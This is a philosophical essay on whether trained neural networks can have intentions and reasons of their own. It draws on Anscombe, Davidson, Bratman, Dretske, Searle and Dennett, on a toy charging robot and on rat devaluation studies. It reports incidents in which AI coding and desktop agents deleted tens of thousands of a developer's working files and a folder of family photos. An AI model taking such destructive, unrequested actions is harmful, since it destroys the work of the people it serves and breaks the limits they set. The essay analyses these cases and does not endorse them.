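# Whether a trained neural network can have intentions, and the practical case for treating AI actions as intentional

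## What an intention is and how a network is trained

An intention is a state that settles what an agent will do and guides the agent towards doing it. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about what kind of state it is, and some deny that it is a state at all. The argument now extends to artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. People give these programs tasks and describe the results as they would describe human actions, saying that the program tried to do something, meant to do it or slipped.

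### Doing and meaning to

In September 2026 news outlets reported a mishap in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted a developer's working files. The developer had asked it to repair some software by working on copies and leaving the originals alone. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), ten of the eleven repair tasks went smoothly. The last involved clearing and rebuilding a test copy of the project. That copy contained 614 folders that were pointers to the developer's working files, and the clean-up followed them. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which about 7,300 were meant to be deleted and 48,218 were the developer's working files. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that this took just over 100 seconds.

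The agent deleted the working files in the sense that it ran a command that removed them. Saying that it meant to delete them adds a claim about what the command was for, and that claim leads to predictions. If the agent was trying to delete the working files, we would expect it to try another route after an error message on the first attempt, and to continue even after discovering that the folders were pointers. If it was trying to delete only the test copy, we would expect that discovery to stop it. The developer's next step also depends on whether the deletion was intended. A developer who thinks it was a slip would add a check for pointers, while one who thinks the agent was trying to delete the files would take it off the machine.

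Intention is often confused with intentionality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines as the power of mental states to be about things or to represent them. Beliefs, hopes, fears and intentions all have this power, but intentions are distinguished by their role in bringing about action. The belief that a folder is empty is about the folder, but a person can hold it without being on the way to doing anything. So evidence that some state inside a network is about files would be evidence of intentionality, but would not settle whether the network intends anything. The adjective "intentional" is used for both concepts. It refers to intention in "intentional action" and to aboutness in Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a system by assuming that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires.

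Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) founded the contemporary philosophy of action, distinguished three uses of "intention": acting intentionally, acting with a further intention, and intending to do something later. All three fit the developer's agent, at least in loose talk. It cleared the test copy intentionally, it did so to rebuild the copy, and during the clearing it intended to run tests afterwards. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word simply changes its meaning between uses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) treats finding what unites them as the field's main task.

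Anscombe also held that actions are intentional only "under a description". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) illustrates this with Oedipus, who with one blow intentionally struck a man and unintentionally struck his father. Anscombe's test for whether an action is intentional under a description is whether a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. A man working a pump can say why he is moving his arm (to pump water) and why he is pumping (to fill the house's supply). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* gives the example of his arm also throwing a shadow on the rock behind him. If he says "I didn't know I was doing that", the question does not apply. In the developer's case, one clean-up operation both cleared a test copy and destroyed 48,218 of the files someone had built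 up over months or years. We can't answer whether the agent meant to do it until we specify which description of the action we are asking about.

Some actions are neither clearly intentional nor clearly accidental. Suppose a man whose job is to pump water into a house discovers that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. Many philosophers would say that he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither wants nor intends their deaths. An agent that had registered the pointers and carried on anyway would be more like this man than like Oedipus, who did not know what he was doing.

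### Two theories of intention

In Donald Davidson's early account, from 1963, a person acts for a reason when they have a favourable attitude to actions of some kind and believe that this action is of that kind. Davidson called this attitude and belief together a "primary reason". *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, a set of notes on the University of Notre Dame's website, explains that on his view the primary reason also causes the action. Suppose someone flips a switch because they want light and believe that the switch will provide it, and the flip also alerts a burglar. They flipped the switch intentionally but didn't alert the burglar intentionally, because their want and belief had nothing to do with burglars. On this account, mentioning the person's intention redescribes the action in terms of the want and the belief, and doesn't refer to anything further.

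An intention can cause a movement without making it intentional. Suppose a man intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, and the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. His intention caused the shaking, but he did not shake intentionally. The intention has to cause the action in the right way, and philosophers still disagree about whether that way can be specified. Likewise, an experimenter who shows that an internal state of a network produces a certain output has not yet shown that the output carries out an intention.

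Michael Bratman's planning theory, published in 1987, treats intention as a state in its own right. An intention commits a person to doing something, which even their strongest desire does not. It controls conduct, stays settled unless there is a reason to reconsider it, and serves as a starting point for reasoning about means. It also has to fit with the person's other plans and beliefs. Someone who intends an end and believes that a certain step is necessary for it is under pressure either to intend that step or to give up the end. Plans usually start out partial, and people fill them in as the time approaches. Bratman's case for having intentions is practical. They let people decide in advance for moments when they will be unable to think clearly, and coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

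The two theories differ on the case of a reviewer who intends to write a book review but hasn't yet opened the book. The reviewer hasn't done anything that could be redescribed in terms of a want and a belief, so on Davidson's early theory the word "intention" has nothing to apply to. In 1978 Davidson conceded that such "pure intending" exists. Bratman's theory accounts for the case easily. The reviewer already has an intention, which rules out promising the same weekend to something else and gives the reviewer a reason to look for the book.

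A person can want to write a review and believe that a free weekend would be enough, yet still not have decided to write it. This counts against the older view that the want and the belief together are the intention. Some philosophers still try to build intention out of desire and belief, and Bratman's theory has a gap too, because people sometimes act intentionally on the spur of the moment, with no evident plan. The choice of theory matters a good deal for a neural network. Davidson's early account requires something that works as a want and something that works as a belief, jointly causing what the network does, while Bratman's requires a further state that settles what to do and keeps it settled.

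Both theories rely on a contrast now known as direction of fit, and the standard illustration comes from Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up with the same words. If both read "butter" but the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his list. The shopper's mistake is in what he bought, and it would be absurd for him to change "butter" to "margarine" on his list. Beliefs ought to match the world, like the detective's list, while intentions are like the shopper's list, which the world ought to come to match. This use of the example goes back to John Searle in 1975; Anscombe was comparing two ways of knowing what happens, not sorting mental states. A list's direction of fit therefore can't be read from its wording, only from whether the list or the contents of the basket are changed when they disagree.

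### From weights to agents

A neural network is a very long calculation. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it as layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by its connection's weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Suppose the numbers 2 and 3 arrive on connections with weights 0.5 and −0.2. The sum is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. A common function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the unit passes on 0.4. If the second weight were −1, the sum would be −2 and the unit would pass on zero.

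That 0.4 is an activation. It is computed for one particular input, whereas the weights stay the same from one input to the next. We could look for anything resembling a mental state in either the activations or the weights. If a network now intended to delete a folder, that intention would presumably be a pattern of activations. The weights would hold at most a standing tendency to form such patterns.

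Training sets a network's weights automatically. For a language model, the kind of network behind current chatbots, most of this training consists of predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given "To be or not to", an untrained network assigns roughly random probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training procedure then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next in the text. The loss is about 0.51 if the network gave "be" a probability of 0.6, and about 0.36 if it gave 0.7. An algorithm calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss slightly, makes the adjustments, and repeats the process over an enormous body of text.

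The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. To turn it into a chatbot, developers first train it on selected examples of requests with good responses, then adjust it to favour the kinds of answer that people rank highly.

That last step is often a form of reinforcement learning. The network produces a whole answer or a whole series of actions. A person, a second network that imitates people's rankings, or an automatic check (such as whether a program runs) then scores the result, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. A common version of the method compares each score with the average. If four attempts to fix a bug score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so the algorithm raises the probability of the steps that led to the two successes and lowers the probability of those that led to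 the two failures. The weights end up storing a rule for choosing actions based on inputs, which engineers call a policy. Unlike next-word training, reinforcement learning doesn't need a right answer that somebody has already written, only a score based on the outcome.

A fully trained network outputs a probability for every word it might produce next. Separate software then draws one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If the only possible words were "delete" at 0.7 and "ask" at 0.3, the software would draw "delete" about seven times in ten over many runs. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, the software in effect squares both numbers and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives roughly 0.84 and 0.16. At a temperature near zero, it draws "delete" almost every time.

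Random sampling makes it harder to attribute intentions to a network, but doesn't rule them out. If an intention settles what an agent will do, a network that gives "delete" a probability of 0.7 seems to have settled nothing before the random draw. But a person can toss a coin to decide where to eat and then be firmly committed to the result. A network can likewise be committed to the outcome of the draw if the rest of the run sticks to it.

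An agent is a language model connected to tools. The surrounding software scans the model's output for commands in an agreed format, carries them out, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. A job may take hundreds of these rounds. The weights normally do not change during the job. Mainly the text carries over from one round to the next, including any to-do list the model has written. In the September case, a network produced probabilities, a sampler used them to draw the words of a clean-up command, and other software executed it.

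A description of how a network was trained does not show that it lacks intentions. Millière and Buckner warn against a similar inference, which they call the redescription fallacy: because training rewarded the prediction of tokens, predicting tokens is all the system does. But later training rewarded other ends too, and the objective that shaped a system is not a full account of what the system came to do. Avoiding the fallacy does not show that networks have intentions either, so someone has to examine the trained network to find out.

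### Truth and use

The agent and its 48,218 files raise two questions. The first is whether a network that learned its behaviour can literally intend anything. The second is practical: whether people can better predict such systems, work with them and take responsibility for the damage they cause by treating their actions as intentional.

A description can be useful without being true. In February 2026 Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked another Anthropic agent, Claude Cowork, to organise his wife's desktop, and by his account it deleted a folder with fifteen years of family photographs. Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, quotes the agent's message that its script had run a delete command on "what it thought was a separate empty folder". The "it" is the script. Hardly anyone would credit a short script with thoughts, but the phrase makes clear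 which assumption failed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, a public record of the same event, has a field for intent, which distinguishes expected from unexpected outcomes "from pursuing a goal". An automatic classifier filled it in as "Unintentional". That label helps to separate blunders from attacks whether or not the agent literally had a goal.

Conversely, a network might have real intentions that are so unstable, or so unlike human ones, that users would predict its behaviour better by ignoring them than by reasoning about them in the ordinary way.

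Some philosophers would connect the two questions. Millière and Buckner report a proposal by Lederman and Mahowald (2024) that language models can be said to have beliefs and intentions if ascribing them gives the most tractable explanation of what the models do. Anyone who accepts this can argue that a model has intentions because ascribing them is useful. But the principle needs its own defence, and it covers only usefulness in explaining behaviour. Users may find it comfortable to talk of an agent's intentions, and a court may find it convenient, even if this doesn't make the agent's behaviour any easier to explain.

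## Whether learning gives a network reasons of its own

A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold, but hardly anyone thinks it intends to warm the room. An engineer wired it to respond that way. A trained network also responds to its inputs, but its responses developed during training, and its engineers may not know how it produces them. Some philosophers think this difference in origin matters. If nobody wrote the response, and the network came to make it because of how the world is, then perhaps the network responds for a reason of its own.

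The argument draws on *Explaining Behavior* (1988), by the American philosopher Fred Dretske. Dretske wrote mainly about animals and people and sometimes doubted that machines could have reasons of their own, so applying the argument to networks goes further than he did.

### From indicating to representing

Dretske started from a puzzle about people. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) describes a man who walks into the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he can get one there. But his legs move because his muscles contract, and they contract because of signals from his nervous system. If biology can explain the whole movement, it is hard to see what remains for his reasons to explain.

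Dretske's solution was to separate two kinds of cause. A triggering cause sets a process off, while a structuring cause explains why the system is arranged so that this trigger has this result. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* gives the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Lockery and Stich imagine a house where warm weather opens the garage door. The warmth bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. That explains why the door opened when it did, but not why anyone connected a thermostat to it. Perhaps the owner wanted to cool the house, let the dog out, or play a joke. Dretske held that reasons are structuring causes. Nerve signals trigger the man's walk to the kitchen, and his belief about the fridge helps to explain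 why his brain is wired so that those signals take him there.

For this to work, a brain state has to be about something, and Dretske's account of how it can be starts with correlation. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993) explains that one thing indicates another only if the probability of the second, given the first, is one. This rules out mistaken indication, so a belief, which can be mistaken, must be more than an indicator. Dretske proposed that a state represents a condition when it has the function of indicating that condition. This allows for error because anything with a function can fail to perform it.

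States acquire such functions through learning. Lockery and Stich use the example of a rat in a cage where pressing a lever delivers food, but only while a light is on. At first, seeing the light has no effect on the rat's paw. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food. After enough repetitions, the perceptual state that accompanies the light causes the rat to press the lever. The state gained that control because it indicates the light, so Dretske concluded that it now represents the light and counts as a simple belief.

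Applied to neural networks, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some internal state of the system indicates a condition in its surroundings.
2. Learning gives that state control of a movement, and does so because of what the state indicates.
3. A state that gains control in this way acquires the function of indicating the condition. It therefore represents the condition, and can misrepresent it.
4. So what the state represents helps to explain why it causes the movement.
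5. A system that moves because of what its internal states represent is acting for a reason.
6. Training can give a neural network states that meet the conditions in 1 and 2, so a trained network can act for reasons.

Dretske explained desire as well as belief. In Ludwig's summary, a pure desire for something is the tendency to build links between indicators and movements when that thing follows. The rat wants food in the sense that getting food strengthens whatever connection led to it. Dretske's account therefore supplies both the belief and the desire that make up what Davidson called a primary reason, which is all an intentional action needs on Davidson's early theory.

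A thermostat comes close to passing the test. The bend of its metal strip indicates the temperature, and the strip controls the furnace because of what it indicates. But an engineer wired the strip to the furnace, knowing that it bends with the temperature and wanting to use that fact, so the explanation of the wiring depends on the engineer's beliefs and goals. The rat's experimenter set up the light and the food, but didn't connect anything inside the rat.

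Daniel Dennett asked why learning should have this privilege over evolution or design. The obvious reply is that without the learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, concedes that this reply is not satisfying. It shows that philosophers want the requirement but doesn't justify it. Butlin suggests a better justification, that an agent should have some independence from the information that went into its original form. A thermostat depends entirely on what its designer knew about metal strips, while a rat can learn a connection between light and food that its ancestors never encountered.

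Dretske's remarks about machines don't fit together well. Butlin notes that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, arguing that nothing artificial could be a product of learning, although *Explaining Behavior* had mentioned learning in neural networks. Yet Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, quotes a letter in which Dretske allowed that people could create an artifact that acquired meaning of its own, so long as it didn't have it "at the moment of creation". The letter fits Dretske's theory better, because if what matters is how a connection came about, it shouldn't matter whether the thing containing it was manufactured.

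### A robot that learns to charge itself

Consider an imaginary robot whose charger has a lamp that lights up when the charger has power. The robot's light sensor is linked to its motor by one connection, with weight w. When the lamp is on, the robot turns to the charger with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^−w)

where e is about 2.718. The formula turns any weight into a probability: a weight of 0 gives 0.5, large positive weights give probabilities near 1, and large negative ones give probabilities near 0. Whenever the robot turns in the light and its battery charges, a training program counts this as a reward and adds 1 − p to w.

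| Rewarded turns so far | Weight w | Probability of turning, p | Next addition, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The additions shrink because the program changes the weight less when the turn was already likely. After three rewards the robot turns to a lit charger about three times in four.

This history explains why the light sensor influences the motor as it does. Turning in the light charged the battery, because the lamp was on only when the charger had power. If someone had wired the lamp to light only when the charger had no power, no turn in the light would have earned a reward, w would have stayed at 0, and the robot would still be turning half the time. So the robot seems to satisfy the requirement that a state gain control because of what it indicates. The engineer didn't choose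 the weight of 1.17 and might not know its value.

The weight alone doesn't show that the requirement is satisfied, though. Suppose the lamp flickered at random and the charger had power half the time, regardless of the lamp. Half of the robot's turns in the light would still earn a reward, so w would still climb, about half as fast per turn. The training program never compares turning in the light with turning in the dark, so it can't detect that the lamp is useless. The robot could reach a weight of 1.17 with either lamp, but only with the original one would it have done so because the light indicated something.

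The robot's history also doesn't explain any particular turn. At a weight of 1.17, the robot ignores a lit lamp about one time in four, and whether it turns each time depends on a random draw. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports that many critics made this complaint about Dretske's account of people. They wanted to know how a belief contributes to each movement it causes, but Dretske explained only why one type of state causes one type of movement.

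It is also unclear what the sensor's state represents. Stich's *Building Belief* (1990) describes an experimenter who closes one switch to turn on the rat's light and another to connect the lever to the food. The rat's perceptual state then indicates that the light is on, that each switch is closed, and that pressing the lever will produce food. Stich sees no way to decide which of these the state has the function of indicating. The robot's state might likewise be about the lamp, the power or the prospect of a charge, since all three occurred together throughout its training. If someone fixes a lit lamp to a bare wall and the robot turns to it, we can't tell whether the robot has mistaken the wall for a working charger or has correctly detected a lamp. The same problem arises for the programming agent that deleted a developer's files. If some state of the network led it to clear the 614 pointer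 folders, that state might have represented them as being inside the test copy, which was true, or as disposable, which was false.

Jerry Fodor, another philosopher of mind, objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the period of learning, when a state's meaning is still forming, and the period afterwards, when the state can be mistaken. As Dennett reports the objection, nothing marks the point where learning ends. Many networks do have such a point, because developers stop training and fix the weights before release. But a robot that keeps learning has none, so it would be arbitrary to say that its state became a belief when p passed 0.70. It would be more natural to say that being a belief is a matter of degree, as Butlin says of agency.

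Ludwig's main objection is that by the time a state has the function of indicating something, it already controls the movement, since it acquires the function by gaining control. So the function, and the content that comes with it, arrives too late to explain the control. The state gained control because it indicated the condition earlier, before it represented anything. The robot's gradual learning doesn't avoid this problem. After one reward the state may have acquired a little of its function, but the next addition to w depends on whether the lamp still goes with power, and would be the same if the state had no function at all.

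I think this objection defeats the claim that content explains the movement, at least as Dretske stated it.

It still allows the weaker claim that facts about lamps and power, rather than any decision by the engineer, explain why the robot turns. That would be enough to show that the engineer didn't make the connection, but not that the robot has a reason in the full sense that the man in the kitchen does.

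Ludwig also points out that a belief isn't tied to a particular movement. Someone who believes that you have insulted them may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. The robot has only one sensor and one movement, so the question of which movement a state will produce doesn't arise. In a language model, a single internal state may affect thousands of different outputs, so the strengthening of one link is a poor model of how the state came to have those effects. *Content, intention, and explanation* makes a related criticism. Even if Dretske can explain single pieces of behaviour, people also carry out long sequences of actions whose steps make sense only as contributions to a goal. Bratman's theory of intention is about such sequences, and nothing in the robot settles in advance what it will do next.

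### Whose purpose it is

John Searle holds that any purpose the robot has comes from us. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he observes that people say an automatic door "knows when to open", and he explains that they use this metaphor because tools are extensions of our purposes. Philosophers distinguish derived intentionality, which a thing has only because of how people use or interpret it, from original intentionality, which it has in its own right. An encyclopedia has derived intentionality, since it is about its many subjects only because people wrote it to be read.

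Searle uses the Chinese room to argue that computers have nothing better. He imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching some symbols with others by their shapes. By following the rules, he gives answers that a Chinese speaker would take for a native's, but he understands none of them. He has everything that a program could give a computer, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. A clerk could also work through the robot's training with pencil and paper, repeatedly adding 1 − p to a number without knowing that the sums concerned a charger.

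But Dretske's argument rests on a history in which a lamp, a power supply and a motor affected one another, not on the sums, and a clerk alone with a pencil has no such history. Searle allows that machines could think if they had causal powers equal to the brain's, and the Chinese room doesn't settle whether a robot that has learned from its surroundings has any of those powers. Searle does show that the learning program can't confer meaning merely by being a program.

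Dennett's example of a vending machine shows what a purely derived purpose is. The machine was built in the United States to accept quarters and later moved to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, coins of the same size, weight and metal. The internal state that releases the drink originally meant that a quarter had arrived, and a quarter-balboa would have triggered it by mistake. In Panama, the same state means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and a quarter would be the mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, only what its owners want it to detect. The charging robot's sensor, by contrast, controls the motor because turning in the light once charged the battery, and that would still be true if the owner sold the robot to a museum as a moving sculpture.

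Dennett doesn't think this difference amounts to original intentionality, because he doesn't think people have that either. He imagines someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect the sleeping body. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots, and it might even start to neglect its passenger. If its purposes are derived because it exists to serve someone else, then so are ours, since natural selection built human beings, in effect, to preserve genes. This comparison doesn't prove that robots have purposes of their own. Dennett concludes that when two interpretations of a state's function fit equally well, in a machine or in a person, there is no further fact about which is right.

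The engineer did choose the reward, however, and could have trained the robot to turn away from the light by rewarding that instead. The rat's experimenter also decided what would earn food, and that doesn't make the rat's expectations the experimenter's. But the experimenter didn't make the rat like food. On Dretske's account of desire, the robot's desire for a charge is just the rule that adds 1 − p after each charge, and the engineer wrote that rule. So the case that the robot has a belief of its own is better than the case that it has a desire of its own.

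Even so, the robot's learned function can differ from the engineer's purpose. Suppose the engineer wanted a charged battery but mistakenly programmed the reward to follow any contact with the charger. Training would then strengthen whatever led to contact, whether or not the battery charged, and the function of the resulting connection would be to produce contact. The engineer's purpose affects that function only through the reward actually programmed.

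In *Responsibility and Decision Making in the Era of Neural Networks*, Bechtel (1996) gave an early statement of the view that learning separates a system's decisions from its designer's. The philosopher Larry May had suggested to him that people who build systems they can't predict are like people who behave unpredictably when drunk, whom we blame for getting drunk. Bechtel preferred to compare designers with parents. We don't hold parents who raised their children as well as they could morally responsible for what those children do as adults, and Bechtel thought we should treat designers who have taken due precautions the same way. He assumed that future systems would resemble people in how they make decisions, including in having motives.

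The comparison depends on that assumption, because something can be unpredictable without making its own decisions, as a die is. Parents also have much less control than a developer, who can choose the reward for every trial, discard a version that turns out badly and start again. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that such systems produce an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

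One might also object that training is something people do to a network, whereas the rat does its own learning. Whether that is so depends partly on what counts as the network. Verhaegh (2009), in *Pre-Determinant Cognition in Neural Networks*, defines a neural network to include the algorithm that adjusts its weights. On that definition, the charging robot teaches itself if it carries its training program on board. A language model usually doesn't teach itself in this sense, because its developers run the training program on their own computers and release the finished weights without it. Its training therefore looks more like breeding an animal than like an animal's learning.

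Breeding can still confer functions. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory that a disposition can get its function from natural selection, from helping an organism to persist, or from learning by feedback. In each case, an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or strengthen the disposition in the past. The system does not have to control this process. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for Dretske, who insisted on learning, than for the broader idea that a history of selection gives states their functions.

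### Copied weights

Suppose an engineer builds a second robot and copies the weight of 1.17 into it. From its first minute, it turns to a lit charger three times in four, though it has never earned a reward. If reasons require a history of learning, the first robot has reasons and the second appears to have none, even though they behave identically. This situation is common, because companies train a language model once and run many copies of it. Almost everyone who uses one is dealing with a machine that never went through the training.

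Butlin's account, read strictly, would exclude these copies. He holds that an output is an action only if the system has gone through a process that includes learning, and by "systems" he means particular implementations. But he allows that a system whose weights no longer change is still an agent, because past learning still explains its outputs. Past learning also explains the copy's outputs. The second robot turns because its weight came from the first robot, which acquired it because turning in the light charged its battery.

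A newborn's heart has the function of pumping blood because of what hearts did for the newborn's ancestors. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) describes philosopher Ruth Millikan's similar view of language, in which a word's function depends on the history of its reproduction rather than on what it does on one occasion. If inherited hearts and copied words keep their functions, copied weights can too. But copying somewhat weakens the claim that the network's reasons are its own, because Dretske wanted reasons that an individual acquires in its own lifetime, and the copy has inherited all of its reasons.

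A robot whose weight came from a random number generator is a harder case. If the generator happened to produce 1.17, the robot would behave exactly like the other two, but no past success would explain the number. Philosophers call the human equivalent "swampman", a perfect replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that the replica would not be an agent at first. Ludwig has the opposite intuition. He argues that if we became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still happily explain their actions by citing their reasons, and that each of us would certainly do so in our own case.

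Ludwig seems right about how people explain actions. Someone who asks why a colleague opened a window wants to hear about fresh air, not about the colleague's childhood. But a theory of what makes a state a reason can include things people don't mention when they give one, just as a theory of what makes something water includes hydrogen, which people don't mention when they ask for a glass. The random case also matters little in practice for large networks. The chance of billions of weights all coming out right by luck is negligible, so any large network that works well has a history behind it.

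### Predicting and producing

Some systems that don't seem to act at all also meet Dretske's conditions. Butlin's example is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts pictures into a thousand categories. During training, some pattern of activation comes to correlate with pictures of pandas. Because of that correlation, the training procedure keeps the weights that make the pattern produce the answer "panda". An internal state thus indicates something, and learning gives it control of an output for that reason, as Dretske's conditions require. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. It performs a function, but so does a heart, which isn't an agent.

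Next-word training resembles AlexNet's training because the text supplies the right answer and the network's outputs don't affect what it sees next. Butlin concludes that a language model with only this training is not an agent, even though people later use it to write long passages in which each word affects what follows. Reinforcement learning selects outputs based on their consequences, and Butlin holds that only training sensitive to those consequences can produce an agent.

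The charging robot shows how small the difference can be. Suppose another engineer never rewards the robot but trains it to predict what a well-behaved robot would do when the lamp is on. The right answer in the records is always "turn". If the program uses the same loss as next-word training and gradient descent with a step size of one, each example adds 1 − p to w, and the weight goes through 0, 0.50, 0.88 and 1.17 as before. But these increases happen whether or not the robot turns or anything charges. Butlin denies that a system trained to imitate an agent in this way is itself an agent, because the value of its outputs explains only why the examples are as they are.

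So two robots with the same weight, sensor and behaviour would differ in whether their behaviour counts as action. That is hard to accept if we want to predict what they will do, since they will do the same thing, but easier to accept if we want to explain why they do it. One robot turns because turning charged its battery, and the other turns because the records contained turning.

Training a network to predict may still select for states that concern the world. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training with natural selection and argues that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. If a network is trained to predict moves in a board game, a state that tracks the board can help reduce the loss, and tracking the board would then be its function. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish a model's immediate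 function, predicting the next token, from the broader ends it achieves by predicting. They consider reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements determine the reward, a possible source of functions that involve the world.

Current chatbots and agents have been trained both on examples and on tasks, so a single output may have two sources. When a programming agent writes a command to clear a folder, it may do so partly because similar commands follow similar text in the examples, and partly because clearing folders led to working programs when it was trained on tasks. The examples give it at most a reason to expect the command, and only the task training gives it something like a reason to issue it. Finding out how much each contributed would take experiments on the network.

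### Function from use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that functions can come from something other than history. On its account, a system has a "deployment function" to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company uses to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded only next-word prediction. The function of each part of the system is then whatever it does that contributes to the whole.

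Nobody designed the parts of a trained network or knows what most of them do, which makes it difficult to say that they have functions. The abstract's response is the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, and the minerals helped by forming plates. On this account, forming plates was therefore the minerals' function.

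The account easily handles copied and random weights, because all the robots with a weight of 1.17 have the same function if their owners use them in the same way. It also allows for error, since a sensor that responds to a lamp on a bare wall does not help keep the robot charged. The account suits researchers who study the insides of networks, too. They usually want to know why a system fails at its present job and care little about what its training once rewarded.

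But if functions come from use, the argument from learning loses what made it attractive. A robot that has the function of staying charged because its owner uses it that way is in the same position as the thermostat. Verhaegh makes a similar point about a network's outputs. He describes a small network that outputs 1 when at least one of its two inputs is 1, and says that this amounts to a judgement about logic only when someone interprets the numbers as true and false. Searle can accept all these functions and still say that the purposes are ours.

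*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that a representation's function depends partly on the later parts of the system that use it, as well as on what caused it. This kind of use doesn't depend on people, since the robot's motor uses the sensor's signal whatever the owner has in mind. On this view, the copied and random robots would have functions of their own from the start. But a furnace uses its thermostat's signal in much the same way. Dretske excluded the thermostat by asking how its parts came to be connected, and anyone who drops that question needs another way to exclude it.

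## The difference between responding to a stimulus and aiming at an outcome

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food and expects pressing to produce it. Or it may press because the sight of the lever now sets off the movement, much as someone who has moved house may drive to the old address while chatting to a passenger. Either way, the rat could meet Dretske's conditions for acting for a reason, because a perceptual state came to control its paw through learning. But a rat that presses from habit isn't aiming at food. The robot that learned to turn to a lit lamp may likewise be responding to the light without aiming at an outcome.

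*Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) traces the contrast to two rival theories in psychology. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a stimulus and a response, but that the animal learns nothing about the reward itself. Edward Tolman held that animals learn which outcomes their actions lead to. While a rat still wants the food it gets by pressing a lever, both theories predict that it will press. Their predictions differ if the rat stops wanting the food before it can learn that pressing now has a bad result.

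### Rats that go off the reward

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them another food regardless of what they did. They then made the experimental group averse to the lever's food and the control group averse to the free food. They did this with injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). When the rats got the lever back, pressing it delivered nothing, and the experimental group pressed less than the controls.

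The control rats had also acquired an aversion, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Withholding the food in the final test also mattered, because a rat that pressed, got a pellet and found it disgusting could have learned during the test to press less. The rats didn't press the lever for food while they were acquiring the aversion, so nothing in that phase should have weakened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it. The rats seem to have learned separately that pressing produces this food and that this food is now nasty, and then combined the two.

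Drummond and Niv contrast short training, such as four daily sessions, with extensive training of about fifteen, after which rats typically keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had learned which of two levers to press for each signal kept choosing the right lever, and those that had developed an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as those that hadn't. Once pressing delivered pellets again, the averse rats pressed less. They evidently disliked the pellets all along, but the dislike didn't affect their pressing until pellets followed it.

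Whether a rat presses less is not a perfect test of whether it has an aim or a habit, as experiments by Balleine and colleagues showed. They taught thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and rewarded them with sugar water in a single session. Some rats had the injection straight afterwards, and others had it six hours later, when it no longer spoiled the sugar water for them. The next day, with no sugar water on offer, the rats injected at once performed the later action less than the others did, but the earlier action just as often. In a second experiment, all the rats had the injection at once, and half then drank sugar water again before the test. That half performed the earlier action less than the rest did.

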